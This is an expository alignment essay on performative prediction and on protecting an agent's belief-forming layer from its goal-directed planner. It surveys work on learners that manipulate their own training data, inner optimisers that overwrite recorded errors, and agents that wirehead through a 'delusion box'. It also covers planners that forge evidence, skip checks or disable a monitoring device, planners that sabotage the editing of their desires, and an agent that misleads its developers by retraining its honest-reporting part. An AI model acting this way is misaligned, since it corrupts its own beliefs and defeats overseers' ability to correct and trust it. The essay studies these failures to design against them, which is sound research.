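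In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning as performative prediction. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. In the drift example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. Repeated retraining moves a forecast of 1 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. They proved that retraining settles in this way whenever the model's influence is weak enough compared with the curvature of the error. If the influence is strong, retraining may not settle. For example, suppose a road is clear with probability 1 − p after a traffic service announces that it will be clear with probability p. A service that starts at 0.2 and keeps retraining will alternate between 0.2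 and 0.8 forever.

Much of this research treats the optimal model as the better target. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that it is typically more desirable because its error is lower, although it is harder to find. That makes sense for a school that predicts which pupils will drop out, because the school hopes to change the outcome by helping them graduate. It would be a mistake for an epistemic layer, because the instrumental layer needs the true chance of the event, and a forecast of 1 misstates it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world so that the model does well. The two-level picture requires the epistemic layer to learn without steering.

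Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's reactions to them are not continuous. Calibration means that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. But he also shows that these forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability announced. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has an expected squared error of 0.25, while one who says 0 or 1 is also perfectly calibrated and never wrong. Training with a stop-gradient does not push a learner away from 0.5, because its forecast already matches the event's probability.

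Influence can also mislead a learner about people it hasn't observed. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app that learns from its existing users and predicts the behavior of future ones. In the worst case, the existing users behave as the app predicted and the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

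### Learners that changed their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether simple learners would accept less accuracy now to make later predictions easier. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the current squared error and reduced the next one. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do it, as Demski's argument would suggest.

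The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added a second level of training, called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this often produced learners that used the trick of making their next question easier. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so one that used the trick kept the whole benefit and was more likely to be copied.

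Krueger and colleagues then rotated the learners between environments, a method they call context swapping. A learner's manipulation now helped whichever learner came next in that environment. Manipulation fell almost to the level seen in ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent replacement still manipulated up to 20% of the time. This is close to an experimental test of Demski's explanation, because the learners mostly stopped manipulating once others could share the benefit.

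Another test showed that an agent can learn to give up immediate reward for later reward even without a second level of training. The agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. The agent was supposed to consider only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. One type of agent learned by averaging the rewards that followed each action. It seldom changed its behaviour, so it usually cooperated just after cooperating and defected just after defecting. Its average reward for cooperating was therefore about as high as for defecting, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

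Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click on. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away some types of user faster. Context swapping did not work well here. The experiments used small networks in artificial settings, and the simulation assumed that recommendations change people's interests. But Treutlein and Hudson later used the results to warn that a stop-gradient may not be enough. If developers try many learning algorithms and keep whichever has the lowest total error, they will tend to select algorithms that influence their own data.

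### An optimiser inside the predictor

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different objection to *Partial Agency*. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a learned part of the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, such as minimising the error recorded in the computer's memory. While the system is weak, the best way to do this is to give good answers. A more capable system might find an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the recorded error or the correct answer. This would happen within a single question, so myopia wouldn't prevent it.

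One commenter thought this unlikely because an inner optimiser would probably have a simpler goal. Evolution selected animals for spreading their DNA, but animals try to avoid pain, which is much easier to represent. A goal about a particular memory location would also be hard to represent, because it would require a detailed model of the computer. The counterargument was that simpler goals would lead to worse scores if the training data were varied enough, so enough training might still produce the dangerous goal.

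Another commenter described how the goal could shift after training had gone well. A system might start out aiming for accurate answers, then learn that a certain memory location always holds the answer its trainers consider correct. Since the two always match, the system could start aiming for the memory's contents instead. If training continued, mistakes in the trainers' answers would favour this change. For example, if 2% of those answers are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer will lose points on 2% of questions, while one that can predict the recorded answer won't.

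Demski agreed that myopia is not quite enough to make a learner change only its beliefs. He had already noted in the essay that parasites might not stop an inner optimiser, because other parts of the network would have too little information about its strategy to exploit it. He claimed only that training can favour partial agency "if the rules of the game remain intact". None of the commenters had evidence that such an optimiser had formed. Their exchange shows that Demski's argument depends on the manipulative part of a network having competitors that can do its job without its disadvantages.

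### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored these problems in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that predicts whatever its users ask it to. The story's characters argue over whether a machine built only for accuracy will make self-fulfilling prophecies.

One defence that readers discussed was to stop the machine from modelling itself, so that it couldn't work out the effects of its own forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that this defence can fail. The machine might learn from its data that the world contains a "superpredictor", a system whose forecasts somehow always come true. It would then try to predict what that system would say and give the same forecast. If the superpredictor is the machine itself, the machine will make self-fulfilling prophecies without recognising its own role in them.

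### Hypotheses that sabotage their rivals

Demski had argued that competition between hypotheses protects a learner from manipulation, but he later found a case in which it encourages manipulation. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting better than its rivals, whether or not it makes the whole system more accurate. Demski compares this to a gene that makes its carriers release a toxic gas. If the gas harms carriers slightly less than everyone else, natural selection favours the gene, even though the whole species suffers.

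He imagines a predictor that contains many hypotheses, each a program that can also write to a diagnostic log. Engineers read the log and pay more attention to the more probable hypotheses. A message that makes the world more predictable helps every hypothesis, so the one that wrote it gains no advantage. But a hypothesis could write a stock tip that leads someone to act in a way none of its rivals predicts. If it gave that event a probability of 0.9 and they gave it 0.01, Bayes' rule multiplies its odds against them by 90. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 8% after one success and 89% after two.

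Hypotheses that make events as hard as possible for the others to predict may come to dominate the system. Demski compares this to a betting market on how long public figures will live, which would pay traders to arrange a death that nobody else expected. The *Joint Scoring Rules* proposal also rewards forecasters for beating one another. This led to honest forecasts in the drift example, but neither forecaster there had a private way to surprise the other.

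One reader objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is just a possible state of affairs, so it can't want anything or write messages. Demski answered that in a working system, a hypothesis could be a program that does many things besides predicting. Saying such a program "wants" to win only means that programs that act this way tend to gain weight. The programs don't need the log to influence events, because they can also do so through forecasts that people use to make decisions.

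It is less clear whether this could happen in a neural network, since gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than comparing a fixed set of competing predictors. Demski suggests it might if a large network works like a collection of smaller ones and training mostly chooses among them. The smaller networks couldn't influence a fixed set of past data, so he is mainly concerned about systems that keep learning while people act on their forecasts.

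## Can the goal-directed part mislead the belief-forming part?

Demski's rule that only prediction errors should train the epistemic layer keeps reward from changing beliefs directly. But the instrumental layer can still influence beliefs by choosing what evidence the agent gathers, including where it looks, which letters it opens and which tests it runs.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine an agent with complete control over its evidence. A device called the delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace the environment's output with anything the agent specifies. The box passes everything through unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

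They consider four agents based on AIXI, which plan in the same way but value different things.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
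| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it consistently |

The agents first have to learn that the box exists. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If the reward-seeker expects to average r without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5. The goal-seeker may need much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal, so if three fake observations would satisfy a goal that takes ten real steps, a probability just above 1 in 128 is enough.

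The prediction-seeker is the most worrying case for the two-level picture, because an epistemic layer would become one if it pursued accuracy and also controlled the agent's actions. It cuts itself off from information about the environment so that its predictions will be correct. If the environment could also damage the agent, the agent would face what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to stay safe but new information brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it can't learn anything about the environment behind the box from output it programmed itself.

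Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But such an agent would have no reason to fill a warehouse or do anything else its owners wanted unless doing so taught it something. Their case is also partly informal, since they present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems.

Like the agent that seized its reward button, these agents don't form false beliefs, because each one's model accounts for the program it chose. The reward-seeker needs to change only one number, so it can leave the rest of its observations untouched. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker do stop learning about the world, which is a separate failure.

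Agents whose goals concern their observations can stop learning about the world and still achieve those goals. Bill Hibbard's remedy is to compute an agent's success from its beliefs about the world, which makes fake observations much less attractive. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. However, the agent then benefits from favourable beliefs, so it matters whether its instrumental layer can produce them by choosing which evidence it sees.

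### Why a Bayesian can't expect good news

A Bayesian agent can expect evidence to change its beliefs, but it can't expect the change to go in a particular direction. Let H be a hypothesis and let e stand for each observation the agent might make. The agent's expected future belief in H is the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e)

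Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first line follows from the definition of conditional probability. The second line holds because exactly one of the possible observations will occur. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

The philosopher Bernhard Salow applies a similar idea to people. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers someone who wants to believe they are popular, whether or not they are. They might try to investigate in a way they expect to produce mostly favourable evidence, but Salow argues that nobody can do this intentionally. As he explains in *Access and anticipation* (2015), people have to allow for any bias they know about when they weigh the results. For example, praise from friends you chose because they always praise you is not much evidence that you are popular.

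### The skipped check

Suppose a household's accounts are in trouble with probability 0.3. The planner (the instrumental layer) avoids bad news and reacts to hints that the epistemic layer doesn't examine, such as the look of an envelope from the bank. It skips checking the accounts 90% of the time when they are in trouble and 20% of the time when they are not, so the overall probability of a skipped check is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. By Bayes' rule, the probability of trouble after a skipped check is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66.

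The table compares an epistemic layer that models this habit with one that treats skipped checks as unrelated to the state of the accounts.

| What happens | How often | Belief in trouble if the layer knows the habit | Belief in trouble if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips the check | 41% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| A check finds trouble | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| A check finds no trouble | 56% | 0 | 0 |
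| Average | | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The ignorant layer's average belief is half what it should be, although every report it receives is true. Its only error is ignoring what the missing reports imply. The informed layer's average stays at 0.30, as the identity requires. If the planner skips the check to keep the agent calm, it has the opposite effect, because the informed layer's estimate of the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.66.

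The planner still has some influence over an informed layer. If the planner skips every check, skipping carries no information and the belief stays at 0.30. The planner can also choose which honest test to run. Suppose the agent will approve a large purchase only if the probability of trouble is below 0.15. A thorough check would clear the purchase 70% of the time. A weaker test that finds two-thirds of problems and never raises a false alarm would report trouble 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, and the agent would approve the purchase.

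A planner whose goal is the purchase will therefore prefer the weaker test. The resulting belief is accurate, because the accounts are in trouble in 12.5% of the cases that pass. The identity fixes the average belief, but the planner can still choose how often the belief falls on the side of a threshold that favors its goal.

### Noticing what is missing

The derivation also assumes that the agent can tell which observation it has made. *Updating for Externalists* describes how the protection fails without this assumption. Agents who can't always tell what their evidence is, but still update in the standard Bayesian way, can design experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in a claim as high as they like, whether or not the claim is true.

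A bias can arise when you fail to register some of your evidence. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 chance that your colleagues like you, and you ask a friend who will pass on a compliment if they do and say nothing if they don't. A compliment raises your belief to 1. If you register silence as evidence, it lowers your belief to 0, so your average belief across the two outcomes is still 0.5. If you don't register it, your belief stays at 0.5 and the average rises to 0.75. *Updating for Externalists* recommends a different updating rule for such agents, the one with the highest expected accuracy among the rules they can follow.

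An epistemic layer has the same weakness if it receives only the results of the planner's investigations. It also needs a record of what the planner could have examined but didn't, and some idea of why. Demski similarly suggested, in an exchange with Steven Byrnes, that it would help to have a strong guarantee that the instrumental system is transparent to the epistemic one.

### Logical inductors

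Demski made a stronger claim about logical inductors, which are one kind of epistemic layer. He wrote that, in theory, a planner that uses a logical inductor can't reliably mislead it, because the inductor's beliefs would account for the planner's schemes. His claim assumes that the hardware, including the input channels, stays intact.

Logical inductors address a gap in ordinary probability theory, which doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a known calculation. If a certain distant digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real predictor can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, including what a planner will do, even if it can read the planner's code.

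*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.30, it will pay or accept 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It is efficient if the computing time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices never let an efficient trader make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

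Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm simulates an economy of traders and sets each day's prices so that no trader can exploit it. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. The designers aimed only to make the method computable and hard to exploit, which are two of the twelve, and proved that the other ten follow.

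In the accounts example, a trader could buy a share in "the accounts are in trouble" each time the planner skips a check. If the price stayed at 30 cents and the share paid $1 in 66% of cases, the trader would gain an average of 36 cents per share. The trader could repeat this without limit, so a logical inductor's price after a skipped check would have to rise towards 66 cents. The price would then reflect the planner's habit, even if nobody had described that habit to the inductor.

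Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the Bayesian identity. In the long run, a logical inductor's current probability for a statement approximately equals its expectation of the probability it will assign later, whether it learns from observation or from further computation.

A planner might try to escape prediction by consulting the forecast and doing the opposite. Suppose it skips the check when the inductor gives skipping a probability below 0.5, and checks otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for statements like this, the inductor's probability settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The planner can make itself unpredictable, but it can't produce a bias that an efficient method could detect.

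### When the channels are not intact

Demski's condition about hardware is justified because a planner that can overwrite the stored probability of 0.30 with 0 doesn't need to select evidence. The identity and the market results describe how a belief responds to information, so they don't apply to an overwritten belief. The actor that set its critic's estimate to 50 had the same kind of access.

Input channels are more complicated. Suppose the belief-forming layer starts with a 0.30 probability that the accounts are in trouble, and the planner forges a clean bank statement in 90% of the cases where they are and never interferes otherwise. A layer that trusts clean statements will lower its probability of trouble to 0. A layer that knows about the forgeries will lower it only to about 0.28 (0.27 ÷ 0.97). Knowing the planner's habits protects the agent from forged evidence as well as from missing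 evidence. But the layer has to learn those habits somehow, and a planner that controls every channel can hide the evidence of its forgeries.

The planner can cause a similar problem without touching the channels. The trader in the accounts example makes money only if someone eventually finds out whether the accounts were in trouble on the days when the planner skipped the check. If nobody does, the shares never pay out and nothing forces the price up from 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee that a logical inductor's average error on a series of statements shrinks to zero if it gets good feedback, which roughly means learning the truth about each statement before judging the next. Demski's condition should therefore also require the channels to carry information about the cases the planner would rather not check, as when a failed payment reveals that an account is overdrawn.

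Even with good feedback, the guarantee applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor convergence bounds, and is "ultimately impractical". A planner that can't fool a logical inductor forever may still fool it for years, and a single deception could lead to an irreversible action. The guarantee also covers only patterns that an efficient trader could exploit, so a planner with far more computing power might follow a pattern that no such trader can find.

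### Relative scale

A design that depends on the predictor keeping up with the planner lacks robustness to relative scale, the property of not relying on a system's parts being about equally capable. The term comes from Scott Garrabrant's essay *Robustness to Scale* (2018), which is about whether a proposed AI system would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if its abilities changed. The essay also covers robustness to scaling up, which means that the system doesn't rely on being too weak to find a harmful shortcut, and robustness to scaling down, which means that it doesn't rely on being nearly perfect.

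Garrabrant describes a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part becomes much more capable, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant's MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) essay on subsystems adds the example of a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce fake data, such as images, and another to tell it from real data. Training can fail if either network becomes too strong, because the contest no longer provides a useful learning signal.

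Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own intelligent parts unless there is a strong explanation of why it will always be able to. The Bayesian identity is part of such an explanation, because it holds however clever the planner is, provided the epistemic layer has the right probabilities for the planner's behaviour. But they become harder to get right as the planner becomes more capable. Suppose the epistemic layer learned that the planner skips 50% of checks when the accounts are in trouble, and the planner has since raised this to 90%. After a skipped check, the layer will put the probability of trouble at 0.15 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.52, when it should be 0.66. The average probability it gives to trouble falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

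Some readers of *Robustness to Scale* doubted that relative scale deserves as much attention as the other two kinds. One commenter thought that developers can often get strong empirical evidence about relative scale. Another saw no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when developers train them in the same way. These points are reasonable for two similar networks, but in the two-level picture one part learns from accuracy and the other from reward, so their abilities may grow at different rates. Developers would have to repeat any test of the parts' relative strength for as long as the agent kept learning.

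### The fraught valley

In the exchange with Demski, Byrnes argued that an instrumental layer that is intelligent and self-aware enough, and determined to corrupt the epistemic layer, will be able to do so if it has any influence over it. But some influence is useful, so he has the more modest aim of allowing as much as possible while making outright corruption hard and complicated.

His essay *Reward Is Not Enough* explains why this might be enough. Early in training, on what Byrnes calls the Path of Incompetence, the planner is too weak or understands itself too poorly to carry out a plan against other parts of the agent. If training goes well, it later reaches the Trail of Corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), where it understands how it is built and approves of it. In the Fraught Valley between these stages, the planner can interfere with the other parts and may still be motivated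 to.

Byrnes wants to narrow the valley from both sides. On the near side, he thinks every obstacle to interference helps by prolonging the period when the planner is too weak to succeed, though he doesn't expect any obstacle to stop a superintelligent adversary. In the accounts example, one obstacle might be a separate device that carries out a random tenth of the checks the planner skips. Out of 1,000 decisions, the planner would skip about 410 checks and the device would carry out 41 of them. About 27 would find trouble, compared with the 12 that a layer that didn't account for the habit would predict. The epistemic layer could then correct its estimate without understanding the planner's reasons. The device would work only until the planner learned how to disable it.

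On the far side, developers would try to give the planner good motives before it becomes able to interfere. Those motives involve concepts such as people, the self and objective reality, which an agent that learns its world model from scratch doesn't have at first. Developers would therefore have to let it learn for a while, then install the motives as soon as its world model could support them. Byrnes suggests teaching the concepts relevant to corrigibility early and self-awareness late, or building parts of the world model in by hand. He calls the problem "a terrifying awful mess" but doesn't consider it impossible to solve.

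Byrnes discusses a related conflict in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, between a planner and a simple learning process that keeps editing the planner's desires to match the reward. He expects the planner to sabotage this process by default. Developers could try to keep the planner ignorant of its situation or protect the process with computer security, but he considers both less promising than a planner that wants the editing to continue.

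## Would an agent able to rewrite itself keep its beliefs protected?

An agent that can rewrite its own code could remove any barrier between its goals and its beliefs, so its epistemic layer will stay protected only if the agent has a reason to leave it alone. A design is reflectively stable if an agent built that way would choose to keep it, and it tiles if the agent would also build it into its successors.

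### Two agents or one

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski doubts that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep a protected epistemic layer. He considers a full agent, which uses every channel of influence it has to pursue its goal. With a protected layer, such an agent would try to maximise utility when acting on the world but accuracy when forming beliefs. Demski calls this "two different consequentialist agents", meaning agents that choose by expected results. If utility and accuracy conflicted, an agent that cared only about utility would have a reason to override the layer and no reason to give its successors one.

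Demski argued that an agent needs the epistemic layer to learn how to act at all, so an agent that rewrote itself to remove the restriction protecting its beliefs would also lose what made it an agent. He adds that this puzzle disappears if learning never produces full agents. An agent that already ignores some of the ways it can influence things can also ignore its influence on its own beliefs.

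A reader objected that it is misleading to describe a predictor as asking how to maximise accuracy. A typical predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to make its predictions more accurate, and doesn't search through possible beliefs for the ones that will score best. Demski agreed that he had overdramatised. He restated the idea as one agent resting on machinery that is not an agent and that moves towards accuracy step by step without planning ahead. In this version, the agent must not be free to manipulate the machinery, because it could then corrupt the process that trains its own policy.

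That removes the second agent but doesn't explain why the remaining one would leave the machinery alone. Demski also thinks that a highly capable agent needs some control over its own reasoning. Someone solving an integral searches among possible manipulations much as a chess player searches among moves. The difficulty is letting an agent choose its reasoning steps without letting it choose its conclusions. Demski suggests that humans may get by with a messy compromise, in which goals bias beliefs but the damage is limited because nobody can fully decide what to believe. An agent with write access to its own beliefs would not have that limit.

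### The pocket calculator

Byrnes offers himself as a counterexample. He wants his epistemic layer to have accurate beliefs, and sees it like his pocket calculator, as a tool that helps him achieve his goals without needing to share them. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he makes the same point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He would enjoy having a copy that plays chess, and wouldn't mind that it "cares" about winning and not about world peace. If he had full access to his own brain, he would not retrain his low-level perception on the signal that trains his plans, because he doesn't want to end up like Ned.

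Byrnes thinks an agent made of separately trained parts can be reflectively stable, but isn't guaranteed to be. If AlphaZero were an arbitrarily powerful agent pursuing its own goal, he would want it to share his goal instead. He would also change some parts of his own brain, including the brainstem, which makes him turn back from safe footbridges.

Another example in his essay shows a limit of the calculator argument. An agent's goals can protect the accuracy of its beliefs without protecting the honesty of its reports. Byrnes imagines an artificial agent whose task is to invent a better solar panel, and suggests training the part that chooses its words on a separate signal that rewards only clear and honest communication. If the agent becomes too keen on solar panels, it will still want accurate beliefs about silicon. But it might get more resources by misleading its developers, so it would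 have a reason to retrain the part that speaks to them.

### Good's theorem

In the reply, Byrnes assumes that accurate beliefs serve almost any goal. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof of something close to this, that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on decision theory.

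Let e stand for each observation the agent might make, and let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of an act A given that observation. The agent can choose now or look first:

EU(choose now) = max over A of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e)

EU(look first) = Σ P(e) × max over A of EU(A | e)

An agent that looks first can take the best act for each possible observation e, while an agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever e would have been. Looking first is therefore at least as good, and it is better unless a single act would be best after every observation.

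Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4. Taking an umbrella gives a walker a utility of 5 in any weather, while going without gives 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Without a forecast, the walker should go without, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes the umbrella only on rainy days and expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather, the expected utility is 7. With one that is right 55% of the time, it is 6, the same as with no forecast, because the walker should leave the umbrella at home even after a warning.

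The same reasoning applies to rewriting the epistemic layer. Any rule for turning observations into beliefs leads the agent to some act after each observation. Bayesian updating leads it to the act with the highest EU(A | e), so no other rule can have a higher expected utility when the agent compares them in advance. Suppose the walker gets perfect forecasts and could install a filter that turns half of the rain warnings into forecasts of dry weather. The walker would feel more cheerful in the mornings but would get wet on a fifth of all walks. Expected utility would fall from 8 to 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 7, so a walker who cares only about the walk will not install the filter.

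Good extended the argument to evidence that an agent already has. Consulting a record is an observation, so if it takes almost no resources, the agent should keep consulting its records until it can learn nothing more from them. An agent would therefore have no reason to block its own access to an unwelcome memory.

However, the probabilities in the proof are the agent's own. A walker who wrongly puts the chance of rain at 0.1 thinks that going without is worth 9 and that a perfect forecast would raise this to 9.5, so they would give up at most 0.5 for a forecast that is really worth 2. Someone certain of dry weather would give up nothing. Good's theorem shows that an agent will approve of learning, judging by its current beliefs, but if those beliefs are already corrupt, it will undervalue the evidence that could correct them.

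### What the proof assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through the proof and finds that it needs more than it seems to. With the requirement of exact probabilities added, the main assumptions are:

- Looking costs nothing.
- Afterwards, the agent will update by Bayes' rule and choose the best act, with the same goals as before.
- Knowing the answer doesn't change what an act is worth in a given situation.
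- The decision to look doesn't affect the facts, and nobody has arranged the facts by predicting what the agent would do.
- The possible observations are mutually exclusive, and the agent can tell which one it has made.
- The agent has an exact probability for each possibility.

Schwarz's simplest counterexample is a choice between a crime novel and a biography. You would prefer the novel for its suspense, but a free plot summary would spoil it and leave you to settle for the biography, so it is rational to refuse the summary. Wheeler reports a common Bayesian response that learning has a hidden drawback in such cases, and that they are not exceptions once this drawback is taken into account. This response works well for the novel, since the summary would take away the suspense.

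It works less well when somebody has predicted your choice. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would pick without any evidence about their contents, and has put $1 in that box. You can read a note that names the box with the money, and you think it is 90% likely to be right. If you don't read it, you will pick a box on a whim and be sure of the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and have only a 90% chance of getting the dollar. The note is free and gives you relevant evidence, but reading it also changes the way of choosing that the psychologist's prediction relied on.

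Schwarz's last case is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Suppose you may look inside the closed box first. Whatever you saw, you would have reason to take both boxes, and the predictor knows this. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist will refuse to look.

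### A cautious agent may refuse evidence

Good's theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the agent has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

For example, suppose the walker still puts the chance of rain at exactly 0.4, but meets a stranger who offers a forecast that could be always right, always wrong, or anything in between. The walker ranks acts by their expected utility in the worst case that the evidence allows. Before the stranger speaks, going without the umbrella is worth 6 and taking it is worth 5. After either forecast, the chance of rain could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so going without is worth 0 in the worst case and the walker takes the umbrella, which is still worth 5. The walker therefore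 does better not to listen.

If this walker could fix a policy in advance, it would choose to hear the stranger out and leave the umbrella at home anyway, which keeps the 6. An agent like this would not want to update its beliefs in the ordinary way each time it learned something. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agents with incomplete models of the world, told Demski that his separation doesn't exist for such agents, because the rule for updating their beliefs depends on the utility function and in some sense even on the policy. Goals would then affect the epistemic layer for a reason unrelated to wishful thinking. Whether the two-level picture is reflectively stable therefore depends partly on what sort of uncertainty an agent has.

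### Confidence that helps

Good's theorem treats a belief only as a guide to action, but some beliefs also affect the outcome directly. Suppose a climber's chance of jumping across a gap is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the chance the climber expects. The climber's belief is accurate only if p is 0.6. A climber made certain of success would be wrong, but would clear the gap 80% of the time. Let success be worth 10 and staying put be worth 0.

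| Cost of a fall | Climber who believes 0.6 | Climber made certain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Jumping is worth −2, so stays put and gets 0 | Jumps, which is worth 4 |
| 50 | Jumping is worth −14, so stays put and gets 0 | Jumps, which is worth −2 |

A climber who could edit their own belief should do so before the first gap. The edit causes trouble at the second gap, where the climber also expects 10 and so will jump. The climber would have to undo the edit between the gaps to avoid this, but someone certain of success sees no reason to.

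Rather than hold a false belief, an agent with full access to its own design would do better to change whatever makes its performance depend on its confidence, such as hands that shake when it has doubts. It would then clear gaps 80% of the time while believing its chance is 80%, so it would jump the first gap and decline the second. The false belief is useful mainly to agents that can't make this change.

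### Beliefs that others can read

An agent can also gain from a false belief when other agents can inspect its beliefs. Suppose a seller believes there is a probability p that another customer will come and pay 100, and so refuses any offer below 100p. The present buyer is willing to pay up to 90, can read the seller's beliefs and always offers the lowest price the seller will accept. If the true probability is 0.5 and the seller knows it, the price is 50. If the seller believes it is 0.9, the price is 90. If the seller believes it is 0.95, they refuse anything below 95, lose the sale and are left with a 0.5 chance of getting 100, which is worth 50 on average.

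Here too an agent that can rewrite itself may not need the false belief. It could adopt a rule of refusing any offer below 90 and let the buyer read the rule. The price would again be 90, and the seller would still know that the other customer is only 50% likely to come, which could matter for how much it spends that evening. But this depends on what others can see and trust. If the buyer can check the seller's beliefs and not its rules, or assumes that the seller would abandon the rule under pressure, only the belief will do. (An accurate belief would also not help an agent that wanted to persuade people of something false and could not lie convincingly.)

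### Pleasure in anticipation

The crime novel suggests a more general exception. People enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer from dread, so a belief can make them better or worse off before anything happens. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker suppose that people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the results of the decisions they make. They find that a little optimism typically adds pleasure in proportion to its size, while the harm from worse decisions is much smaller, growing roughly with the square of the optimism.

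A street vendor's decision shows where the square comes from. The vendor chooses what share of a full load to bring. Customers will buy a full load if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains. Suppose the loss is 10 times the squared difference between the share brought and the share customers would buy, so bringing too little on a sunny day also causes a loss. The best share then equals the probability of sun, and a vendor who overestimates that probability by b loses an extra 10b² on average. Suppose also that looking forward to a sunny day is worth 2 times the probability the vendor assigns to it.

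| Overestimate | Gain from anticipation | Cost of a worse decision | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The best overestimate is 0.1. In this example, some optimism is worthwhile however little pleasure it brings, because a slight change to the best available decision does almost no harm.

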